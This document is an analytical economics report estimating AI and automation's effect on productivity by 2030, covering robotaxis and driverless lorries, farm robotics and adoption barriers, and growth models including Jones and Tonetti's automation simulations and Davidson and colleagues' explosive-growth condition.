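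Waymo still prepares for each new place by mapping the streets and testing with specialists at the wheel, and it is doing the same in Germany, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Tesla relies on cameras and less detailed maps, which should make a new city cheaper to enter if the software is good enough. Simulation could reduce the real driving needed, and Baidu now trains its cars in a simulated road environment, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). But a company has to know about a situation before it can simulate it. Construction crews arrange their cones differently every night, and Waymo's cars kept making mistakes around them after more than 200 million miles.

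Regulatory approval has not sped up in the same way. In the United States, the federal government sets standards for the vehicle and the states decide who or what may drive it. California requires permits from two agencies. In February 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City because the legislature didn't support it. Lyft and Baidu hope to carry passengers in London in 2027, but this depends on regulators and the companies have no launch date, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). Regulators can also withdraw approval. When California imposed its ban, Waymo was using freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Because the same software drives every car, a fault that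 regulators find in one state can stop the service in all of them.

Old rules can hinder driverless vehicles even where nobody objects to the technology. Federal law requires the driver of a lorry that breaks down to put warning triangles on the road within ten minutes. A driverless lorry has no one to do this. In December 2024 regulators refused Aurora's request to use flashing lights on the cab instead, but they gave it a temporary waiver in October 2025.

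Vehicle supply may soon matter more than permission to operate. Waymo opened its newest van, the Ojai, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). The Chinese company Zeekr makes the van, and the United States puts heavy tariffs on Chinese electric cars and restricts Chinese technology in connected vehicles. Tesla makes its own cars and plans a plant near Berlin that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year, but production there will not start until 2029.

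Each city also needs depots where staff charge, clean and repair the cars, and remote workers who help when a car is stuck. In California, Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, the same rate as in the second (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that rate, a car that drives 60,000 miles a year would need help about 300 times, or ten hours of a worker's time if each request takes two minutes. Remote help is therefore unlikely to hold the service back. Depots are harder to provide because they need land and a large electricity connection in the middle of a city.

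Insurance probably helps driverless cars spread. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than with human drivers. Insurers should eventually charge less as a result. However, a fault can affect all of a company's cars, so an insurer could face many claims at once after a bad software update.

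Drivers have had some success in delaying the change. The Teamsters union persuaded California's legislature to pass a bill requiring a human in heavy driverless lorries, but the governor vetoed it in 2023 and again in 2024. Opposition is likely to grow as driverless vehicles become more common. Robotaxis are still too few to have cost many people their jobs, so the political response so far may be a poor guide to the response once they do.

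### How fast could the fleet change?

The United States has about 285 million registered vehicles, and dealers sell about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, equal to 5.6 percent of the fleet. The average car is almost 13 years old, and most new cars sold today will still be on the road in ten years.

Suppose that a share $s_k$ of the vehicles sold in year $k$ are driverless. If annual sales are $S$, the fleet stays at $N$ vehicles and owners scrap none of the driverless ones in the period, the driverless share of the fleet after $T$ years is:

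$$\frac{S}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{T} s_k$$

If the driverless share of new-car sales rises by 5 percentage points a year, from 5 percent in the first year to 50 percent in the tenth, the driverless cars sold over the decade equal 2.75 years of total car sales. Multiplying 2.75 by 16/285, the ratio of annual sales to cars on the road, gives 15 percent. So even when half of all new cars are driverless, about 85 percent of the cars on the road still need a driver.

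Robotaxis change this result because each one drives much more than an ordinary car. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or 11,000 per vehicle. Waymo's figures for California imply just over 60,000 miles a year for each of its cars. But according to Hubbard, 47.9 percent of those miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1 percent a quarter earlier. Each car therefore provides about 32,000 miles of passenger travel a year, nearly three times as much as an ordinary car.

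Robotaxis also wear out sooner. The second-to-last column below is based on the assumptions that a robotaxi lasts five years, or about 300,000 miles, that all driverless vehicles sold are robotaxis, and that total travel stays the same. Only the previous five years' sales are therefore still in service.

| Driverless share of sales | Share of fleet after 10 years, private cars | Years until half of fleet | Share of travel after 10 years, robotaxis | Years until half of travel |
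|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 5 points a year | 15% | 18–19 | 32% | 14–15 |
| Rises 10 points a year | 31% | 13 | 64% | 8 |
| 100% from the first year | 56% | 9 | 80% | 3 |

Robotaxis therefore roughly double the travel that driverless vehicles could provide after ten years if sales rise steadily. With them, half of all travel would be driverless four or five years sooner. The gain is smaller than their mileage suggests because they have shorter lives and drive some miles empty, which cancels much of the advantage.

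The sales path matters far more, and even the slowest one in the table is ambitious. It requires 800,000 driverless vehicles in its first year, more than 200 times Waymo's fleet. Tesla's planned Berlin plant could supply them, but probably not before 2030. Providing even 1 percent of American travel would take about a million robotaxis. Waymo tripled its rides in 2025. If it kept tripling them every year, it would provide about 0.1 percent of American travel at the start of 2030. Its growth has recently been slower, with California rides in September up 50 percent on a year earlier.

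The calculation could underestimate how quickly private cars become driverless if a software update can convert existing ones. Tesla has sold millions of cars that it said had all the necessary equipment, but Musk admitted in January 2025 that those with an older computer would need it replaced. Owners would also need their states' permission and someone to accept liability. An update that worked on even a quarter of these cars would add more driverless cars by 2030 than all the robotaxi factories now planned.

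Long-distance freight could also switch to driverless vehicles faster than the car fleet. The big American haulage firms replace their lorries about every five years, and a new lorry can cover over 100,000 miles a year. Once driverless lorries are cheap and legal in most states, much motorway freight could move to them within a decade.

### Trains, ships and aircraft

Other kinds of transport could already do without some of their crews. Automatic metros have run since the early 1980s, and the mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless freight trains across Western Australia, on its own track and far from most people. In 2024, however, the US railway regulator adopted a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. Removing the crew from a freight train would save little per tonne anyway, because a train with two people on board can carry as much as a few hundred lorries.

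The same is true of large ships, where 20 or so people look after thousands of containers and maintain the engines. The International Maritime Organization does not expect its mandatory code for autonomous ships to take effect until 2032. Airliners must have two pilots, even though autopilots do most of the flying. Manufacturers had hoped to let one pilot rest while the other flew alone during the cruise. In 2025 Europe's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A new airliner takes most of a decade to design and certify, so almost every aircraft that airlines will fly in 2030 has already been designed for two pilots.

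### What if driving pay disappeared?

About four million Americans drive for a living, roughly half of them in heavy lorries. Their pay, including benefits and self-employment earnings, totals about $300 billion a year, or 1 percent of GDP. By the first-order rule, if machines did all this work for nothing, productivity would rise by about 1 percent. That is more than the 0.7 percent gain in the modest scenario for 2030, but only a third of the gain in the substantial scenario. Spread over 20 years, this gain would add 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

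The net gain would be smaller at first, because sensors, depots and remote staff cost money. Waymo belongs to a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong. That loss doesn't show what a ride costs, because the division includes other ventures and Waymo is spending heavily to expand. But robotaxis probably aren't saving the economy much yet.

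On the other hand, firms would earn more from each lorry. American regulations require drivers to take a ten-hour break after 11 hours at the wheel. A driverless lorry can travel the 1,000 or so miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix without that break, so a firm could move the same freight with fewer lorries. Cheap overnight freight might also let companies put warehouses in different places, just as electric motors let them rearrange factories. The rule leaves out gains from this kind of reorganisation, which would take years to arrive.

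Most driving is unpaid. At an average of 35 miles an hour, Americans spend about 90 billion hours a year at the wheel, nearly a third as many as they spend on paid work. Being able to read or sleep on the way to work would be worth a great deal to them, but GDP would include almost none of that value. If they sold their cars and took robotaxis, GDP would include the robotaxi company's driving, although it never included their own. The effect of driverless cars on measured growth could therefore be much smaller or somewhat larger than their effect on people's lives.

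### An estimate for 2030

These ranges are judgements, and they include driving as well as office work.

| Transport and warehousing, start of 2030 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share, m | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Diffusion share, d | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gain per use, a | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Share of the sector's work done with AI, m × d | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Saving on the sector's labour costs, m × d × a (log) | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.063 |
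| Addition to economy-wide TFP | 0.005% | 0.03% | 0.13% |

Driving accounts for about a third of the sector's pay, and office work, route planning and customer service for about 30 percent. The central value of m is based on the assumption that AI can affect 60 percent of the office work and a fifth of the driving, mainly taxis and motorway freight in states with good weather and willing regulators. The rest of m's possible range depends on how well the vehicles handle snow, city deliveries and loading bays.

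In the central case, almost all of d comes from office staff, who use AI for about a quarter of the affected work, and driverless vehicles do only about 1 percent of the sector's driving. In the high case they do 6 percent, which would take about 60,000 driverless lorries, each running twice as many hours as today's lorries. American firms buy about 250,000 heavy lorries a year, so factories could build that many, but Aurora would have to go from hundreds of lorries to tens of thousands in three years. If d is about 5 percent now, as in energy, reaching the central value requires an adoption speed of 0.45, and reaching the high value requires 0.66.

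The last row assumes that the sector's pay is about 2 percent of GDP. It leaves out drivers who work for shops, builders and other firms outside the sector, but including them would barely change the central figure because so few driverless vehicles would be on the road by 2030.

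## What slows AI and robots on farms?

Farming mechanised earlier than most other work, and its productivity has grown nearly three times as fast as that of American business overall. But many farmers still don't use digital tools that have been on sale for twenty years, and people pick most strawberries by hand.

### Where farm productivity came from

Jones and Tonetti estimate that TFP in American agriculture grew 3.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2021. To find out how much came from automation, they imagined that farmers kept buying better machines but used them only for jobs that machines already did in 1950. At least 28 percent of the growth would have disappeared (22 to 39 percent with other values of σ). The same restriction would have removed 87 percent of TFP growth in private business as a whole.

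Jones and Tonetti's figures also imply that about 0.9 of the 3.3 points came from giving machines new jobs and another 0.9 from improving the machines in jobs they already did. Up to 1.5 points came from everything else, which probably includes better seeds, livestock breeds and pest control. The split is uncertain because they relied on ChatGPT to judge which farm jobs machines did in each decade. If automation was half as fast as they estimated, up to 2.9 points came from everything else.

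Robots are therefore only one way for AI to raise farm productivity. Better seeds and chemicals may matter more, but they take longer to reach farms.

### Who uses digital tools

*America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (Lim, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) gives adoption rates from a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) survey for 2023. Small family farms are those that take in less than $350,000 a year, and large ones are those that take in at least $1 million.

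| Tool | Small farms | Large farms | Most common reason for adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic steering | 9% | 70% | Less tiring for the driver |
| Yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps | 13% | 68% | Higher yields |
| Variable-rate application of seed, fertiliser or pesticide | 5% | 45% | Lower spending on inputs |
| Wearable sensors for livestock | 1% | 12% | Higher yields |
| Milking robots | – | 19% | Saving labour |

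Large farms gain more from a tool because they spread its cost over more land. Large family farms also produced half of the value of farm production in 2024, though they were only 5 percent of all farms, according to All Ag News' *Small Farms Dominate In Number, Not Production Value*.

Automatic steering was used on 5.3 percent of corn land in 2001 and 58 percent in 2016, according to USDA data reported by KFGO. Its adoption speed was 0.21, nearly twice the tractor's and close to the 0.23 in the modest scenario. At that speed, even one of the sector's great successes would take about 20 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption.

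Adoption can also fall. The USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) shows the share of farms using any precision tool falling from 27 percent in 2023 to 22 percent in 2025. RFD-TV's *Southern Farmers Expand Online Buying, Reassess Precision Ag Tools* links the decline to tight budgets. Some of the decline may be survey noise, since New Jersey's figure dropped from 27 to 9 percent and farmers rarely stop using a steering system they have bought.

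### What farmers can buy in 2026

John Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, began selling a driverless kit for tillage in February 2025, after testing it with customers for five years (John Deere, 2025). The farmer maps the field beforehand, sets up the tool and leaves (AgriNews, *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers*, 2025). The driver can then haul grain while the tractor works (AgWeb, *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying*). Smaller driverless tractors are also appearing, including an 85-horsepower electric one from Amos Power (Hill, *More driverless tech for Amos Power's 85hp electric tractor*, 2026).

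In the spring of 2026, Quint Pottinger of Kentucky became the first American farmer to plant an entire crop without a driver, according to *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026). His tractor planted 2,000 acres and could run about 18 hours a day, so he could use a smaller tractor and planter than he would otherwise have needed. If other farmers can copy this, driverless machines might help small farms more than earlier digital tools did. Pottinger still needs a driver for the harvest.

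Targeted spraying has spread faster. John Deere's See & Spray uses cameras to find weeds and sprays only those. *See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024* (John Deere, 2024) reports that the system covered just over 1 million acres that year. John Deere (2025) reported that it covered more than 5 million acres in 2025 and that customers used nearly 50 percent less of the herbicides it targets. The 2025 area is still under 3 percent of the land that Americans plant with corn, soybeans and cotton.

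Trials with seven universities also found that soybean yields rose by about two bushels an acre, Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network reports. At $10 a bushel, that is worth $20 an acre, four times the $5 fee for spraying a growing crop. Farmers pay the fee only if the system saves them money, according to CropLife's *John Deere Customers Use See & Spray Technology Across Five Million Acres*. The yield result needs repeating because it covers a single season and the manufacturer took part in the research.

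Carbon Robotics sells a machine that kills weeds with lasers, which suits vegetable growers who now pay people to weed by hand. In October 2026 the company cut jobs in several departments and blamed economic conditions (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle ag-tech startup Carbon Robotics reduces workforce, citing economic conditions*).

Fruit picking is much harder, because the robot has to find ripe fruit behind leaves and detach it without bruising it. In 2020 Boaz Arad and colleagues tested a sweet pepper robot in a commercial greenhouse. It picked 61 percent of the peppers in conditions that suited it but only 18 percent in the crop as it normally grew, and took 24 seconds per pepper. Newer robots are better, and a few companies have supplied strawberry pickers to commercial growers. But growers may have to change the plants, for example by training apple trees flat against wires. An orchard lasts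 about 20 years, so many growers will wait until they replant to make such changes.

### Three more planting seasons

Midwestern corn farmers get one crop a year, so a planting robot that fails in May can't get another full trial until the next spring, whereas a software company can test a product one day and improve it the next. Only three American spring plantings remain before 2030. Simulation helps with steering and recognising weeds, but it can't show how a new practice would affect yields in a future drought.

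Farmers also keep tractors for decades. John Deere's tillage kit fits only its large tractors built since about 2020, although it also sells kits for some tillage tools made since 2016. Profit in Deere's large farm machinery division fell from $604 million to $406 million in the latest quarter, partly because it shipped fewer machines (24/7 Wall St.'s *Deere Q4 2026 Earnings* (2026)). Kits like Pottinger's let a farmer automate without buying a new tractor, so slow replacement matters less for driverless tractors than for cars.

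Money is a more serious obstacle. Lim and colleagues found that 52 to 85 percent of small farms, depending on type, had profit margins below 10 percent, compared with about a third of large ones. Older tools brought modest gains. Using data up to 2013, the USDA Economic Research Service found that mapping raised operating profit on corn farms by almost 3 percent, guidance by 2.5 percent and variable-rate equipment by 1.1 percent. One bad harvest can erase gains of that size. Sometimes, though, a lack of money speeds up adoption. Pottinger automated after three years of drought, when his lender told him to cut costs or get out.

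Milking robots show that a profitable machine can spread slowly. They have been on sale since the 1990s, and *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026) estimates that they raise a dairy's net returns by 13 percent. Yet in 2021 they accounted for only 6 percent of American milk. They are most common in herds of 50 to 149 cows, while half of all American cows live in herds of more than about 1,300. One robot milks about 60 cows, so a large dairy would need dozens, and such a dairy can already milk cheaply with hired workers in a big parlour. Robots also need skilled people to look after them, so *Automatic Milking Systems* describes the net saving in labour as unclear.

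Poor internet is a smaller problem than it used to be. In 2025, 85 percent of farms had internet access, but only 55 percent had a broadband connection. A tractor can steer or spot weeds without broadband, but remote supervision and large uploads need a good signal. John Deere (2026) now offers factory-fitted satellite receivers on its combines.

### Data, repairs and approvals

Modern farm machines record what a farmer plants, sprays and harvests on every part of a field. Manufacturers generally agree that the farmer owns these data, but ownership does little for the farmer if the records won't work in another company's software. Some farmers also worry that landlords or suppliers could use the data to bargain for more money. High Plains Journal's *Deere introduces JD, AI assistant* (2026) describes an assistant that draws advice from years of a farm's records. Switching to another brand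 will get harder as the assistant becomes more useful. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given owners of connected machines the right to pass their data to other companies. The United States has no equivalent federal law for farmers.

Repair problems can also slow adoption. Fixing some faults requires software that John Deere long reserved for its dealers, and a farmer who waits three days for a technician during harvest can lose part of the crop. Colorado passed a law in 2023 that requires manufacturers to give farmers repair tools, and in January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and two states sued John Deere over its restrictions. Until farmers trust that they can get a driverless tractor running again quickly, many will prefer an older one they can fix themselves.

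New seeds and chemicals face much longer delays. According to industry surveys, a new pesticide takes about 12 years to get from discovery to sale, and a genetically modified crop trait takes about 16. AI can suggest molecules and genes much faster, but companies still have to grow plants for several seasons and satisfy regulators in each major export market, so a pesticide discovered with AI today is unlikely to affect harvests before the late 2030s. Conventionally bred crops and some gene-edited ones can reach the market sooner.

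### Migrant workers and robots

American growers can bring in foreign workers for seasonal jobs on H-2A visas, which have no annual limit. The government approved about 385,000 such jobs in 2024, nearly five times as many as in 2010. Employers must provide housing and pay at least a set wage, which the Labor Department lowered for most of these workers in October 2025. Cheaper labor gives growers less reason to buy picking robots, though deportations give them more, since about two in five American crop workers lack legal status. Because cows need milking all year, dairies mostly can't use the visas and so have more reason to automate. *Modern Challenges and Resilience Strategies in the US Dairy Industry* notes that large California dairies rely heavily on immigrants and that the upfront cost of robots holds adoption back.

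The best evidence on how farms respond to losing workers comes from the end of the bracero programme in 1964. At its peak, the programme brought nearly half a million Mexican farm workers a year to the United States. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel found in 2018 that farm wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most workers than in other states. Tomato growers switched to a harvesting machine that engineers had already developed, along with a tougher tomato to suit it. Growers cut production of crops that had no good machine, such as strawberries and asparagus. A labour shortage before 2030 would therefore speed up the adoption of driverless tillage and robotic milking, but it could also increase strawberry imports.

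### Advice by phone

About five in six of the world's 600 million farms cover less than two hectares (five acres). Their owners have little use for a driverless tractor, but most can get a phone. In 2019, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach combined several trials of farming advice by phone and found that it raised yields by 4 percent and the odds of using recommended inputs by 22 percent, at very low cost.

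Fiona Burlig and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, giving some farmers an early forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers whose forecast was worse than they had expected planted 22 percent less land, which saved them from spending money on crops likely to fail. In 2025 India's government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. No randomised trial measured how much those forecasts helped, and most trials of phone advice used recorded messages or texts, not AI. A chatbot that can answer questions and recognise a diseased leaf might help farmers more than those messages did, or it might give harmful advice that sounds certain.

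In a country where farming makes up a quarter of GDP, a 4 percent rise in farm output would add about 1 percent to GDP, more than twice the high estimate for American health care. That rise in output would require no new machinery.

### Could 1 percent of GDP hold back the rest?

Farming is only about 1 percent of American GDP, but nothing can replace food, so farming's share of spending would rise if its output fell behind demand.

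That is unlikely to limit growth soon in a rich country, because people don't eat much more as they get richer. If a 10 percent rise in income increases demand for farm products by 2 percent, the extreme scenario's 32 percent gain would increase demand by only about 6 percent. USDA's measure of farm productivity, which also counts purchased inputs such as feed and fertiliser, has grown by about 1.5 percent a year since 1948. At that rate, four years of growth would meet the extra demand. The United States also exports about a fifth of its farm output.

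A real shortage would be more serious. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that taking about 5 percent of the world's staple crops off the food market raises their prices by 20 to 30 percent. But even if all American farm output fell by 5 percent and its price rose by 30 percent, farming's share of GDP would only reach about 1.2 percent. Slow adoption of robots wouldn't cause such a shortage, because farmers could keep using the machines they have. Poor countries are more exposed to higher food prices, because families there may spend half their income on food.

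### An estimate for 2030

These ranges are judgements for American farms and include both physical and office work.

| Farming, start of 2030 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share, m | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Diffusion share, d | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Gain per use, a | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Share of the sector's work done with AI, m × d | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| Saving on the sector's labour costs, m × d × a (log) | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.054 |
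| Addition to economy-wide TFP | 0.0005% | 0.003% | 0.02% |

The central m is based on assuming that AI can affect half of farmers' planning and paperwork, a third of field driving, and a small share of milking and weeding. The high m would require robots that can pick crops in ordinary fields. If d is about 5 percent now, reaching the low value by 2030 requires a speed of 0.21, the same as for automatic steering on corn land. The central value requires 0.35 and the high value 0.60. A driverless tractor saves most of the driver's time, but the central a is only 0.25 because the equipment costs money and someone still has to supervise the machine.

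The last row assumes that farm pay, including the value of farmers' own work, is about 0.35 percent of GDP. It leaves out savings on chemicals, which could easily be larger than the savings on labour. American farmers spend roughly $20 billion a year on pesticides. Halving pesticide use across a fifth of that spending would save $2 billion a year, or about 0.007 percent of GDP, which is more than twice the central estimate for labour savings.

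## Do the slowest sectors cap growth or only delay it?

The estimates for health care, energy, transport and farming all stop at 2030. Some forecasts have growth of 15 or 20 percent a year continuing long after that. For those forecasts, it matters whether a sector that AI barely changes this decade permanently limits growth or only delays it. Economists have built models that produce each result.

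### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet still takes four players about as many minutes to perform as when it was written. Factories meanwhile produced more per worker every year and paid higher wages. Musicians' pay had to rise too, or they would have left for other work. Concerts therefore became more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Baumol's cost disease is this rise in the relative cost of whatever improves slowly. When σ is below 1, slowly improving industries take a growing share of spending, and the whole economy's growth rate falls towards theirs.

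*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), applies this idea to AI, which they treat as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. They concluded that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. In one version of their model, firms automate the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, and growth stays steady. That would explain why growth didn't speed up when electric motors and computers took over so much work. But they found that growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

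### When one industry's suppliers improve unevenly

Baumol's argument is about where people spend their money. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023), in *Bottlenecks*, proposed that uneven progress also slows innovation, because a new product often needs several inputs to improve together. Carmakers, for example, had good electronics long before they had batteries good enough for a mass-market electric car.

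"Bottlenecks: Sectoral Imbalances and the US Productivity Slowdown" measures how unevenly productivity grew among the suppliers of each of 462 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. When the variance in suppliers' productivity growth was twice as high, the industry's own total factor productivity grew about 0.9 percentage points more slowly. The paper estimates that American manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if the variance had stayed at its 1977–87 level.

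This is a correlation, and the same shock could hit an industry and its suppliers together. Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results when they used technological progress abroad to isolate part of the variance. A published *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* objects that the paper does not address the main turning points since the Second World War: the slowdown of the early 1970s, the recovery of the mid-1990s and the slowdown a decade later.

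If the finding carries over to AI, very fast progress in software alone might help a maker of medical instruments less than modest progress by all its suppliers. It also means a breakthrough in a lagging industry could release gains that other industries were already prepared for. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes the three economists' prediction, which they call "perhaps even rash", that productivity will take off rapidly once the lagging industries speed up. Acemoglu, one of the three, expects almost nothing from AI this decade, but he has helped make one of the better arguments that bottlenecks only delay growth.

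### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation speeds up further automation but weak links slow it down, and ran it forward from 2020. Either people or machines can do a task, and firms switch to machines once they become cheaper. The switch saves nothing at first, because the two cost the same at that point, but in later years productivity at the task grows as fast as the machines improve. Since 1950, machines in American business have improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

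The gains compound because part of output pays for research. Research produces ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people. Firms then automate more tasks, output rises, and the research budget rises with it.

Two things slow this loop. First, ideas get harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research spending has to grow by 3 percent to raise the stock of ideas by 1 percent. Second, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so the tasks people still perform limit output. These tasks also limit research, because research in the model uses the same goods as everything else.

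If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and explodes shortly before 2060. (Income becomes infinite in the equations, which in practice means that they no longer describe an economy.)

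The model has changed a little since the March 2026 version. In Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the slow case is almost the same, but growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent, in 2040 according to the blog Bayesian Investor.

The fast case has already proved wrong about its early years. It begins with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the latest yearly growth in American labour productivity. If growth departs from its past trend in 2027 instead, the explosion moves to the mid-2060s.

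The best evidence for the slow case is the historical record. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarises Jones's argument that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Each of these technologies may have been necessary just to keep growth from slowing, and the same could be true of AI.

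### Cap or delay in the same model

In this model, weak links cap growth if there are essential tasks that machines can never do. Growth then rises for a long time before falling to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow case, the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so most people now working would not live to see growth statistics that could show whether weak links cap growth or only delay it.

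There is also an in-between case, in which some human tasks always remain but their share shrinks towards zero. The outcome then depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When total output, and with it research spending, grows by 1 percent, the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is below 1, each round of the loop is smaller than the one before and growth settles at a steady rate. If Φ is above 1, the rounds get bigger and growth explodes. They give this approximation:

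$$\Phi \approx \frac{\hat\psi_\ell + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g}$$

Here $\hat\psi_\ell$ is the rate at which people get better at their tasks (0.5 percent a year), $x$ is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and $g$ is the initial growth of total output (3 percent). The table applies the formula to other values of $x$ and σ.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year, x | Φ if σ = 0.1 | Φ if σ = 0.3 | Φ if σ = 0.5 |
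|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the historical estimate) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7% (historical estimate, all business) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

With σ at 0.3, growth eventually explodes if $x$ is above 1.75 percent a year, and the historical estimate is 1.7. Jones and Tonetti's fuller formula puts Φ at 0.95, just below the threshold. But they use 0.36 for the long-run share of income that goes to owners of capital, while the parameters they list imply 0.41. With 0.41, Φ is about 1.1, and growth explodes even if automation continues at its historical pace, though still very slowly. The slow case is therefore weak evidence for a permanent cap. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, though this takes far more than a century.

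### A history measured by ChatGPT

The estimate of 1.7 percent, like Jones and Tonetti's figures for farming, is based on ChatGPT's answers. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to read the literature on each industry, but instead asked ChatGPT to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each one and judge what fraction of each task machines did in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

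They tested how much their account of the past depends on these answers. If automation proceeded at half the rate in ChatGPT's answers, machines' lead over people in American business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, leaving almost no difference to extrapolate. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the lead from 3.6 points to 2.2, while raising σ to 0.5 increases it to 6.2.

These tests cover the history but not the simulations, though the formula above gives some idea of how the simulations would change. If ChatGPT's estimated rate is twice the true one and nothing else changes, Φ is about 0.6 and growth settles at 1.3 percent a year, slower than today. An error of that size is quite possible, because the estimates come from a language model that had to guess, for instance, how much of the inspection work in a 1957 car factory was done by machines.

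### Research fields that improve one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get much faster growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Anton Korinek, who led the work on the 2030 scenarios, is a co-author. Their model divides research into fields that help one another. For example, better software gives chip designers better tools, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. In the model, growth explodes if these feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

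A simplified version of their condition shows why several fields can explode when none would do so alone:

$$\sum_i f_i\, r_i > 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the percentage by which technology in field $i$ improves when research effort there rises by 1 percent, and $f_i$ is the share of the field's research that AI does. Suppose the world's capacity for AI research grows by 1 percent. Research effort in each field then rises by $f_i$ percent, and the field's technology improves by $f_i r_i$ percent. If improvements in every field add equally to AI research capacity, the sum of $f_i r_i$ across fields is the further percentage growth in capacity that the first 1 percent produces. When this sum is above 1, each round of growth is larger than the last.

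Suppose $r$ is 0.8 in software, which is too low for an explosion in that field alone. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, so $r$ is about 5 for computer chips. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of chip research, weighting each field's $r$ by AI's share of the research gives 0.8 + (0.05 × 5) = 1.05, which is enough for an explosion.

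Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress. In that simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other fields together produce a singularity (infinite growth in the equations) within six years.

The value of $r$ for software is uncertain. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50 percent that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress. It gives 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for building more chips. These figures are judgements that assume AI has already automated AI research.

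### Why one model takes six years and another takes forty

The assumption about σ matters most for the 5 percent of chip research that AI does. In the simplified sum, AI and human effort within a field are fairly good substitutes (σ of 1), so that 5 percent can keep speeding up the research indefinitely. If σ is 0.3, even unlimited AI on 5 percent of the work raises a field's research effort by only about 2 percent, unless the human researchers change jobs. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". With bottlenecks, their result would therefore require AI's share of research outside software to keep rising quickly.

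Jones and Tonetti assume that firms automate 1.7 or 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, so automating half of them takes 41 or 17 years. Davidson and colleagues instead ask what happens once AI does all software research. The Bayesian Investor post attributes nearly the whole dispute to this difference in speed. It forecasts that general-purpose robots will match a typical worker around the end of this decade and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. It also argues that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks stops mattering once no essential task needs a person, which is correct in Jones and Tonetti's model. But the robot forecast goes well beyond the evidence from farms and roads, where machines still struggle with fruit hidden behind leaves and traffic cones on motorways.

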